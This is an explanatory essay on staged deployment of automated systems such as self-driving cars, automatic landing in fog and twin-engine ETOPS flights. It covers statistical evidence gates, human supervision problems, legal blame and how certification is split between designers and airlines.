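# Staged deployment and operator responsibility in high-stakes automated systems

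## What staged deployment means, and who counts as the operator

Staged deployment means introducing a dangerous technology in steps and widening its use only as experience with it grows. Airliners that land themselves in fog, driverless taxis and AI systems that issue prescriptions have all entered use this way. Anyone who deploys in stages has to decide how much a period of safe use proves, and who is responsible for the harm when a step goes wrong.

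Each level of use is a *stage*, with its own limits on place, conditions, numbers or human oversight. The *gate* to the next stage is the evidence required before use may widen. A *step back* is a return to a narrower stage after a failure, whether a regulator orders it or the company chooses it. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) describes a small example, a research project's release plan for its experimental cars. A human first drives each car on a test site at about 5 km/h, then without that limit. Next, the team runs the automated functions in a controlled environment, with a safety driver ready to take control. The team then tests the whole demonstration without guests before showing it to the public on a test track.

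Companies deploy in stages because testing beforehand can't settle whether a system is safe enough from rare and deadly failures. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use produces enough data to show that a self-driving car is safe, yet nobody can justify large-scale use without that confidence. Staged deployment eases this problem because a small fleet can hurt only so many people, and its safe operation supports a somewhat larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a statistical version of this by Bishop and colleagues, who call it confidence bootstrapping. An assessor uses the safe operation so far to calculate a deliberately pessimistic chance of getting through the next limited period without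 a failure. The company deploys within that limit, and the new experience then tightens the next prediction.

The decision to begin the first stage must still rest on something other than experience. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, argue that mass deployment also requires confidence established before any extensive safe driving, because affordable trials are too short. Staging can limit harm, but the remaining harm falls on people who share the road with the early fleet, while much of the benefit goes to later users.

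A stage's limits are clearest in its *operating envelope*, the conditions in which a system has permission to work. For cars this is called the operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the conditions for which the designer built the system, including weather, geography, time of day and kind of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Guidance from the University of York requires the vehicle to drive safely inside the envelope, detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If the designer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the envelope, the guidance suggests narrowing it.

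### Pilot, airline, manufacturer

The word "operator" causes confusion in this field because it has two meanings. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses it for the control-room worker who watches an automated plant and steps in when something goes wrong. In aviation, it commonly refers to the airline.

On an ordinary flight, the pilot is the *supervising human*, the person at the controls or watching the system. Elsewhere this could be a driver, a safety driver in a test car or a physician who reviews a machine's prescriptions. The airline is the *operating organisation*. It trains the pilot, sets the roster, maintains the aircraft and decides how soon to replace a doubtful part. The manufacturer is the *designer*. Years earlier, it decided what the autopilot would do, what the displays would show and when the automation would pass control to the pilot, which is called a *takeover*.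 One company can fill two of these roles, as when a taxi firm runs cars it designed.

The human supervisor has the least time to act and usually the least say over the system. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do."

### Who must watch the road

The standard vocabulary for cars comes from the engineering body SAE International, which launched its scale of driving automation in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels. The table follows the plain wording of two summaries, PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

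| Level | What the feature does | Who must watch the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | The human | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The human | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | The human, constantly | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | The system, but the human must take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
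| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and never needs a takeover | The system | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | The system | None in general use |

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for the motorway and a Level 0 feature for parking. The levels also don't rank quality. A Level 2 system may steer well for hours, but its driver still has to watch it constantly. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the human's job more than the machine's, because from Level 3 upwards the person in the driver's seat is not driving while the feature is on.

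### How much a clean record proves

Many gates require a set number of landings or miles without a failure. If *n* trials pass with no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*.

If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* trials pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate than that would pass all *n* trials less than one time in twenty.

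*Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to roughly 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

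Bounding the rate of milder failures takes far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. A gate for cars will therefore tend to rely on minor crashes and injuries, in the hope that a system with few of those will also have few deaths. That hope is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the rule of three.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that neither the system nor the conditions change. Real operation meets none of these assumptions fully. Salako and Muhammad, who study software that makes repeated safety decisions in a car, restrict their count to one slice of driving, such as signalled city junctions on dry days at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one software version. Even there, they concede, successive decisions may depend on each other, so independence is "only approximate,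 at best". In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor who suspects that tests are linked can eventually lose confidence in a system as clean results accumulate, perhaps because a very long clean run starts to look like the same easy test repeated. The effect disappears if the system is simple enough that it might contain no faults, which is plausible for a reactor's shutdown system but hardly for a self-driving car.

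The level of detail in the records also matters. A log may record only that a car's safety monitor failed four times, without separating needless braking from missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

Staged deployment, by design, makes the other two assumptions less likely to hold. Designers improve their software between stages, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that people expect the machine-learning core of a self-driving car to get better with testing. A wider stage also changes the operating conditions by definition. A million failure-free miles on dry streets by day put a limit on the software's failure rate only for that version and in those conditions. Whether the next version may drive at night in the rain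 is partly a matter of judgement. Some statistical methods carry evidence across a software change, but the ones that Salako and Muhammad cite require further assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement.

### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

Early stages usually rely on a human supervisor as the safeguard, so how well they limit harm depends on that person's attention. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement undermines itself, writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

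Manual control skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when they have to take over. By then, something has probably already gone wrong, and the task demands more than ordinary skill. The operator also needs to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that workers who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who must act within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

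Bainbridge's best-known point is about attention. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can monitor the source instead, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making people keep a written log doesn't help much, since they can copy down numbers without taking them in. The more basic problem is that the designer installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a human, and then asked a human to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

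This complicates staged deployment, because the longer a system runs without incident to qualify for the next stage, the more out of practice and less attentive its human supervisor is likely to have become.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the attention problem in two experiments. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine was meant to detect system malfunctions, and the experimenters measured how well they noticed the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant in some conditions, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially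 worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one.

The automation's steadiness therefore seems to have made them less attentive, and steadiness is what designers aim for. But when monitoring was their only task, people did it very well however reliable the automation was, which complicates Bainbridge's picture. Competition from other tasks apparently matters as much as boredom. These experiments probably overstate how well real supervisors monitor, because an experimenter has to fit enough failures into half an hour to count them, while the supervisor of a mature system may wait months for one. Experts become complacent as novices do, and simple practice does not cure it, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

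### Blame and the moral crumple zone

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) finds little evidence in the American record that the law moved responsibility from pilots to designers as autopilots took over the flying, even though people are poor at supervising automation. In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic entirely under automatic control while most of its crew played cards and read. Litigation over autopilots began in the 1950s, and the courts applied existing rules to the new machines.

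In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner had flown into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because its switch had no guard. The claim against the maker, Bendix, failed because the manual warned of the danger. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a malfunctioning autopilot threw an aircraft into a violent manoeuvre and injured a passenger. A jury cleared the airline, but the appeal court reversed the verdict and required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a light aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet, and the court blamed its pilot for not using the autopilot. A US regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, underlies such rulings by making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it.

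The cases are less uniform than the paper's title suggests. In *Nelson* the burden fell on the airline, but in *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft* an appeal court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer after evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. Elish and Hwang themselves call the early cases mixed, and they put more weight on the regulation and on the difficulty of proving a malfunction, since a crash tends to destroy the evidence. Their history still supports the claim that control moved to the automation while legal responsibility stayed mostly with pilots and the airlines that employed them.

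Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish finds examples in the Air France 447 disaster and the Uber test-car death in Tempe, and examines at length the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and operators who thought there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. Management had also left a known problem with clogged filters unresolved. The presidential commission described these systemic causes but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor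 incident.

Certification can determine the same result in advance. US guidance for small aeroplanes required that a pilot be able to recover from an autopilot malfunction by starting to correct it three seconds after recognising it, or one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies behind those figures. Elish argues that an autopilot that gives the pilot that much time has officially worked, so only the pilot can have failed.

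She does not claim that it always happens. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and the inquiry had gone on for months before the press took up the story. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that public bias runs the other way, and that people routinely prefer worse-performing humans to better-performing machines. Both views can be true, since Woods's concerns whom people trust beforehand and hers concerns whom they blame afterwards.

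A more serious objection is that supervising humans are sometimes negligent, and a label that casts them as victims can excuse them. The pilot in *Klein* had an autopilot that would have coped with the turbulence, and left it off. Elish accepts much of this. She says that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse, and that holding humans accountable is reasonable. By her definition, a person who had real control and misused it is outside the crumple zone. But inattention is both a personal failing and a predictable result of the job.

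In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) suggest that a driver who chooses to browse for a podcast may be more culpable than one whose mind drifts to dinner. They asked 250 people to judge a crash in which a car had driven itself well for a long time, then suddenly demanded a takeover, and the driver did not take over. Each participant read one of five versions of the driver's behaviour and rated responsibility on a 100-point scale. Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they still blamed the driver most, by more than 50 points over the car or its manufacturer. They blamed the daydreamer about as much as the driver who had chosen a distraction.

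The law could make the distinction that these participants did not. Punishment may well stop a driver from picking up a phone, which is a good reason to keep it, but if Bainbridge is right, it cannot keep people attentive when they are unable to be. Blaming the driver also need not reduce the company's blame. A designer who knows that many drivers will reach for a phone after an uneventful hour has a duty to plan for it, even if each of those drivers is careless.

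## Automatic landing in fog and twin-engine flights over oceans

Aviation regulators were expanding permission for dangerous operations in steps decades before driverless cars existed, and two of those permissions are unusually well documented. One lets an airliner land itself in fog too thick for its pilots to see the runway in time. The other, ETOPS (originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes), lets a twin-engine airliner fly hours away from the nearest airport. ETOPS concerns engine reliability, not automation, but it is included here because its requirements for each step are numerical, so anyone can calculate how much meeting them proves.

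### Landing without seeing the runway

Britain formed its Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945 by merging two government research teams at Martlesham Heath, an airfield in Suffolk. According to *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024), by that November the engineers had fitted test aircraft with radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, and with links to their autopilots. They had also equipped the airfield with an instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark the runway's centre line and the correct angle of descent.

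Passengers first landed this way almost twenty years later. On 3 June 1965 Britain's Air Registration Board approved the Hawker Siddeley Trident's "Autoflare" system, which raised the aircraft's nose just before touchdown to soften the landing. A week later a British European Airways Trident used it at Heathrow with eighty passengers aboard, as the trade-journal note *Ear-to-ground* (1965) recorded. The weather was fair, according to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a thread on a pilots' forum. The crew could therefore watch the runway all the way down and take over if the system went wrong.

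Several airlines claim later firsts in automatic landing, but the dates rest on weaker sources. Pan American claimed the first passenger landing with all three axes under automatic control, in February 1967. According to *Trident Autoland*, another forum thread, the French airline Air Inter made the first commercial landing in real Category IIIa fog in January 1969, though MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* dates a "true blind landing" by a Trident to November 1966. Whichever dates are right, the airlines practised in weather clear enough for pilots to check the result before they relied on the system in poor visibility.

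Regulators describe each stage with two numbers. The *decision height* is the height at which the pilot must abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around) unless the pilot has the required view of the runway or its lights. The *runway visual range* is the distance a pilot can see along the runway, as measured by instruments beside it. In the table, the rows for Categories I and II give the customary US limits. The other rows follow *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*, circular 120-28C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 1984.

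| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft (60 m) or higher | At least 1,800 ft (550 m) |
| II | 100 to 200 ft (30 to 60 m) | At least 1,200 ft (350 m) |
| IIIa | Below 100 ft (30 m), or none | At least 700 ft (200 m) |
| IIIb | Below 50 ft (15 m), or none | 150 to 700 ft (50 to 200 m) |
| IIIc | None | No limit |

A pilot landing in Category IIIa conditions can still see enough to steer along the runway after touchdown, while in Category IIIc a pilot could not see well enough even to taxi to the terminal. International guidance no longer uses the three subdivisions of Category III, but they show most clearly how permission for automatic landing expanded to lower visibility.

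### How redundancy buys permission

How far down this table an aircraft may go depends mainly on what happens after a fault. A *fail-passive* autopilot disconnects safely. Under the 1984 circular, a single failure should not push the aircraft significantly off its path, leave it hard for the pilot to control, or make the controls do anything the pilot cannot readily notice. The pilot must then fly without the autopilot, and so must be able to see.

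The FAA therefore gave fail-passive systems a decision height of 50 feet and limited them to Category IIIa. An airliner on final approach descends at roughly 12 feet per second, so the pilot decides whether to land about four seconds before touchdown, or slightly more because raising the nose slows the descent. A pilot who cannot see enough at 50 feet, or who loses sight of the runway below that height, must go around. A go-around is also the normal response if the autopilot fails.

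This takeover is easier for the pilot than the ones Bainbridge worried about. The pilot only has to go around, a rehearsed maneuver that works from any height, and doesn't have to diagnose the fault or land by hand in fog. To grant approval, the FAA required that an aircraft be able to go around safely from any point before touchdown. It also accepted fail-passive landing only where the designer had shown that faults would rarely force a go-around below 100 feet, and only for aircraft types on which trials had proved the concept. The FAA had given an earlier permission for aircraft up to about the size of a Boeing 727, after considerable experience persuaded it that some of its first criteria were too strict.

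A *fail-operational* system has enough spare equipment to finish the landing after a fault. It normally needs no decision height, at which the pilot must be able to see enough to continue the landing. Instead, it has an *alert height*, set at 100 feet or lower. If a required part fails above the alert height, the crew gives up the Category III landing. If the part fails below that height, the remaining equipment completes the touchdown.

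One typical arrangement uses three autopilots, so that if one fails, the other two can check each other. Another uses two autopilots with two channels each. The FAA required that no common failure could disable both redundant systems, and it allowed the systems to be of different kinds. Designers had to show that an unsafe landing was "extremely improbable", which in US certification conventionally means about one chance in a billion per flight hour. A low alert height shortens the period at risk. For Category IIIa, designers calculated the risk over the time from 100 feet to touchdown, normally around ten seconds. A second, unrelated fault is very unlikely in so short a time.

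Below that height, the usual relationship between pilot and machine is partly reversed, because the designer has accepted responsibility for a system that can finish the landing without the pilot's help. Unnecessary intervention becomes one of the hazards, so the cockpit displays should not prompt the crew to attempt a go-around if an engine fails, and the designer may suppress warnings of minor faults that need no action. The pilot may still intervene on a strong suspicion that the aircraft is not performing properly.

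The FAA applied the same reasoning to steering along the runway after touchdown. The aircraft needed at least a fail-passive steering system below 600 feet of visual range and a fail-operational one below 300 feet, with 150 feet as the eventual limit. In practice, the FAA kept the limit at 600 feet at any US airport that lacked suitable lights and visibility instruments, however capable the aircraft was.

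A step back can even happen during a flight. If part of a fail-operational system fails early enough, the crew may continue using the remaining equipment as a fail-passive system, as long as visibility is good enough for Category IIIa and the pilot sees the runway before reaching 50 feet.

### What the airline had to demonstrate

An airline needed its own approval to use a certified aircraft in fog, and that approval covered the airline's training, maintenance and procedures. The aircraft's flight manual had to state that meeting the performance standards "does not constitute approval to conduct Category III operations".

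Under the 1984 circular, an airline seeking Category IIIa began with a visual range limit of 1,000 feet. Over at least six months, it had to complete 100 successful landings with the system, on passenger or training flights. If the FAA accepted the results, the limit fell to 700 feet. For Category IIIb, the limit fell from 600 to 300 feet at suitably equipped airports. The FAA could require fewer landings from a small fleet that would otherwise take unreasonably long, and more if failures occurred.

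By the rule of three, 100 landings without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. No airline could have flown enough trial landings to show a rate as low as one in a billion, so the case for the system's safety had to rest on the designer's analysis and tests, particularly the argument that no single fault disables both halves. The 100 landings were better evidence for a less strict requirement, that the landing function be available on at least 99% of approaches. Even for that they were weak evidence, because a system that worked exactly 99% of the time would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 landings in a row.

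The trial landings were probably most useful as a test of the airline. Crews filled in a form for every attempt, recording roughly where the wheels touched and whether a pilot had to intervene. If they abandoned an attempt, they gave the reason and the height. The FAA could then tell whether a problem came from a badly maintained receiver or from an aircraft taxiing through the radio beam. For a year after it was approved for the lower limit, the airline sent monthly summaries. It also had to report, as soon as possible, any fault that made a crew intervene below 100 feet in poor weather.

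Each captain had to demonstrate two approaches with the automatic system to a company check pilot or an FAA inspector, and complete an automatic landing from one of them. The captain also had to demonstrate a go-around begun so low that the wheels might touch the runway. Captains repeated the test at least once a year. Instructors could freeze a simulator at or below 50 feet to show what the runway should look like in different visibilities and crosswinds. The task is narrow enough to rehearse, which helps against the fading of skills that Bainbridge described, although a yearly check provides little practice.

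Airlines now apply under the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), which describes an acceptable way to get and keep permission for landings in all three categories and for take-offs in low visibility. It replaced the operational part of the older circular, whose last edition, the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999), also covered installing and approving the aircraft's equipment. The FAA cancelled the 1999 edition on 20 May 2026 under a new circular, AC 20-191.

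### Two engines and the sixty-minute rule

In 1952 a piston aircraft engine failed about once every 4,000 hours, according to industry figures collected in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of the rules for extended twin-engine flights (ETOPS). The next year US regulators barred airliners with two or three engines from any route that took them more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport at the speed the aircraft could hold with one engine stopped. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and regulators exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964 but kept the rule for twins. In 1977 the FAA allowed some twins 75 minutes over the western Atlantic and Caribbean, where airports were plentiful and the weather was mild.

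Boeing asked for more in 1980, as it prepared to sell the twin-engine 767. Lynn Helms, who then ran the FAA, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. His main doubt was whether one engine could power everything else the aircraft needed, including its electrics, hydraulics and ice protection, perhaps after the failed engine had damaged the airframe. Engine reliability worried him less. Boeing answered with extra sources of electrical power and a way to suppress a cargo fire throughout a long diversion. Helms had reportedly softened by the time he left in 1984.

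A representative of British airline pilots objected that the change would be "tantamount to permitting single-engine passenger flights over water". McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer with no long-range twin to sell, called it a totally new risk. The pilots' objection had merit, because after one engine stops, the passengers are on a single-engine flight. The FAA responded by making single-engine flight rare and limiting how long it could last.

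On 1 February 1985 a TWA 767 flew from Boston to Paris under a 75-minute limit, with eleven FAA representatives watching the engine readings. That June the FAA published the terms for 120 minutes. It raised the maximum to 180 in December 1988 and allowed 207 in parts of the North Pacific from 2000. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) made longer limits possible. By December 2011 Boeing had approval for up to 330 minutes on some versions of its 777, according to AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011).

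Early engine trouble did little to slow the extension of ETOPS. An FAA official admitted surprise at how often engines had problems in the first six months, several times because poor maintenance had left them short of oil. In January 1988 three 767s, two of them on ETOPS flights, diverted with engine trouble within four days. All three landed safely, so a supporter could argue that the system had worked, but the diversions also showed that engines were still failing in service. The following month a new FAA head, under strong pressure from manufacturers, ordered staff to speed up their work on letting twins fly up to 180 minutes from an airport.

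### What 250,000 engine-hours prove

The designer must normally first show that the world's fleet of one aircraft type with one type of engine has accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours, though the FAA may accept fewer if other evidence compensates. The designer must then show that the fleet's rate of in-flight engine shutdowns is low enough for the permission sought. According to DeSantis, the original limit of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours came from a calculation of the risk that both engines would stop for unrelated reasons during a 120-minute diversion. Boeing's figures also showed that existing engines could meet it.

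| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Independent double failures per 100 million eight-hour flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 2 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The last column comes from this calculation. At the 180-minute limit, each engine has a 0.00002 chance of stopping per hour. Two engines running for eight hours make 16 engine-hours, so the chance that one of them stops is 16 × 0.00002 = 0.00032, or about once in 3,100 flights. Defense Daily gives about once in 6,200 flights, using the same method with half the shutdown rate. After one engine stops, the other has to run for up to three hours, and the chance that it stops too is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.0000000192, or about 2 double failures in 100 million flights.

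In general the risk is 2 × *T* × *D* × *r*², where *T* is the length of the flight, *D* the length of the diversion and *r* the hourly shutdown rate. Because the rate is squared, halving it cuts the risk to a quarter, while doubling the diversion only doubles the risk. This is why the risk decreases from the top of the table to the bottom even as the aircraft fly further from land. The figures are deliberately high in one respect, because an aircraft is three hours from an airport for only part of the flight. They may be too low in another, because the surviving engine has to work harder.

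The risk estimate depends on the shutdown rate, which 250,000 hours of operation don't fix very precisely. If a fleet has had exactly five shutdowns in that time, its measured rate is 0.02 per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were 0.042, the expected number of shutdowns would be 10.5, but there would still be about a one in twenty chance of five or fewer. So we can say with 95% confidence only that an engine that has just met the 180-minute standard has a true rate below about 0.042, roughly double the limit. Because the rate is squared, the risk of a double failure could be more than four times the figure in the table. Even 250,000 hours without a shutdown would be too few to confirm that an engine meets the 0.01 standard, because by the rule of three they show only that the rate is below 0.012, again with 95% confidence.

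Evidence about engine reliability improves as aircraft fly more hours. The FAA tracks the world fleet's shutdown rate as a 12-month rolling average, and a hundred twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year. Seven shutdowns in that time would put the true rate below about 0.018 per 1,000 engine-hours with 95% confidence. For an airline with ten such aircraft, a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 and keeps the airline above a limit of 0.01 for a whole year. The FAA therefore promised not to withdraw an airline's permission over a high rate alone.

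The shutdown rate is also measured before the engines are fixed. Before approval, the manufacturer normally has to find the cause of each shutdown and list a fix, which airlines must then adopt. Under the 120-minute standard, an engine with a rate of up to 0.05 could qualify if the listed fixes would bring it down to 0.02. Approval therefore depended on both past failures and a forecast that the fixes would work. The forecast was right on the whole. The FAA reported in 2007 that shutdown rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower, half the rate it had once thought the industry could achieve.

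The gate also gave airlines a reason to maintain engines better, as did the cost of shutdowns. At a 1991 seminar, airline staff put the average cost of a shutdown at $850,000, while an industry study estimated average yearly profit per aircraft at about $639,000. United Airlines began applying ETOPS maintenance to its four-engine 747s, though the rules did not require it, and had far fewer shutdowns.

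### When both engines stop for the same reason

The calculation multiplies two probabilities, but that is valid only if the failures are independent. On 23 July 1983 an Air Canada 767 took off with half the fuel it needed because of a mistake in converting units. Both engines stopped, and the captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed at a former air force base. A month later a United 767 lost electrical power and both its engines overheated. The crew shut the engines down and restarted them after the aircraft had fallen about 4,900 feet. In August 2001 a twin-engine airliner with a fuel leak that its crew had not recognised glided to a landing on an island in the eastern Atlantic. The second engine's reliability did not provide independent protection in any of these cases.

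Even if such events are a small share of shutdowns, they can cause more double failures than independent causes do. Suppose one engine shutdown in a thousand has a cause that also stops the other engine. A shutdown occurs on 0.00032 of eight-hour flights, so shared causes would produce 32 double failures in 100 million flights, compared with 2 from independent causes. The two risks are equal when shared causes account for about one shutdown in 17,000. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet would need more than 800 million engine-hours to have that many shutdowns, too many for a share that small to be measured at any practical gate.

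Regulators therefore have to deal with shared causes through design and maintenance. ETOPS aircraft need at least three independent sources of electrical power. Airlines restrict work on both engines during the same maintenance visit, so that one mechanic does not make the same mistake twice. The 2007 rule added an alert that warns the crew, while they can still divert safely, that they lack the fuel to reach their destination. The ban on shared failure modes in automatic landing serves the same purpose, and in both cases regulators rely on the argument about design for assurance that the failure count cannot provide.

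Shared causes of failure also weaken the case for having more engines. Dick Taylor, the Boeing vice-president who led the campaign, had a commercial interest in this argument, but he pointed out that running out of fuel stops every engine. Fires and losses of cabin pressure can also force any airliner to divert. The FAA accepted much of this, and in 2007 it extended many ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport.

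In 1987, a study that the FAA commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a different weakness. The time limits assumed still air, but a strong headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, perhaps beyond the time the aircraft could suppress a cargo fire. The researchers also complained that nobody had clearly stated how the regulators assessed the risk, and that the FAA didn't require airlines to rehearse a diversion on one engine, so a crew might fly its first one with passengers on board. DeSantis recounts that the FAA at first resisted a pilots' union's request for the report, then released it a year later. Later rules addressed part of the criticism by requiring validation flights and flight tests of single-engine diversions.

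### Separate approvals for designer and airline

As with automatic landing, ETOPS requires two approvals. The designer obtains the first for a particular combination of aircraft and engine, under the FAA standard *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. The flight manual must then include the statement "This finding does not constitute operational approval to conduct ETOPS." An airline that buys the aircraft must obtain the second approval before flying it across an ocean on a long-diversion route.

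Under the 1988 terms, an airline needed no minimum experience for 75-minute approval. Approval for 120 minutes required a year of flying the same combination of aircraft and engine, and approval for 180 minutes required another year at 120. The airline also had to train crews and dispatchers, monitor oil consumption and engine condition, and keep each route within reach of airports that were open and had acceptable weather. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) sums up the purpose as "preclude and protect", meaning that the airline should prevent diversions where it can and keep them safe when they happen.

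The division also determines who must respond to failures. If the world fleet's shutdown rate exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the makers of the aircraft and engines what they are doing about it, and it can order repairs or withdraw the type's approval. If one airline's rate is high, the airline must investigate its own programme and report. If further shutdowns suggest a systemic problem, the FAA can shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the permission until the airline has fixed it. The FAA directs each step back at the organisation best placed to remove the cause. Pilots must handle the diversion, but they aren't responsible for a worn bearing or a loose oil fitting merely because they were at the controls.

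The arrangement worked as intended in March 2003, when a bearing failed in one engine of a United 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles. The crew shut the engine down and flew for 177 minutes on the other, against headwinds, before landing safely in Hawaii.

### Early ETOPS and the Boeing 777

The same requirements could have made the 777 hard to sell. Boeing launched the aircraft in 1990 with two engines and a range of about 7,500 nautical miles. Under the existing rules, it would have had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport until its fleet had flown 250,000 engine-hours, and an airline would then have needed up to two years to reach 180 minutes. Rivals with three or four engines could cross the Pacific on the day of delivery. Boeing asked for a 180-minute limit from the start, which became known as "Early ETOPS".

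The FAA had reason to be cautious, since it had already considered two such proposals from engine manufacturers and neither engine had lived up to expectations. Tony Broderick, a senior FAA official, also pointed out that service experience had both tested the machine and given the agency confidence in an airline's maintenance, dispatch and crew training, which no test by the manufacturer could show.

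In May 1994 the FAA nevertheless set special conditions under which the 777 could receive 180-minute approval together with its basic certificate, without the usual service record, as a notice in the Federal Register (2003) recalls. The main elements survive in the current standard for designers:

- The designer must identify relevant faults in its earlier aircraft and show how the new one avoids them.
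- It must design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns, test it, and then take it apart for inspection.
- If the aircraft relies on an auxiliary power unit, a small extra turbine that generates electricity, one must run through 3,000 simulated flights.
- At least one aircraft must fly long simulated ETOPS routes, including the longest permitted diversions on one engine.
- The designer must report each problem to the FAA, trace its cause and resolve it.

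Boeing also gave the 777's engines a "budget" of permissible shutdowns and divided it among their components, so that each part's supplier had a reliability target. Before delivery, Boeing ran a 1,000-cycle test programme that included shutting engines down in flight and flying for three hours on one engine. United flew 90 of those cycles as a simulated airline operation (Norris, Flight International, 1995), which gave some evidence about the airline as well as the aircraft.

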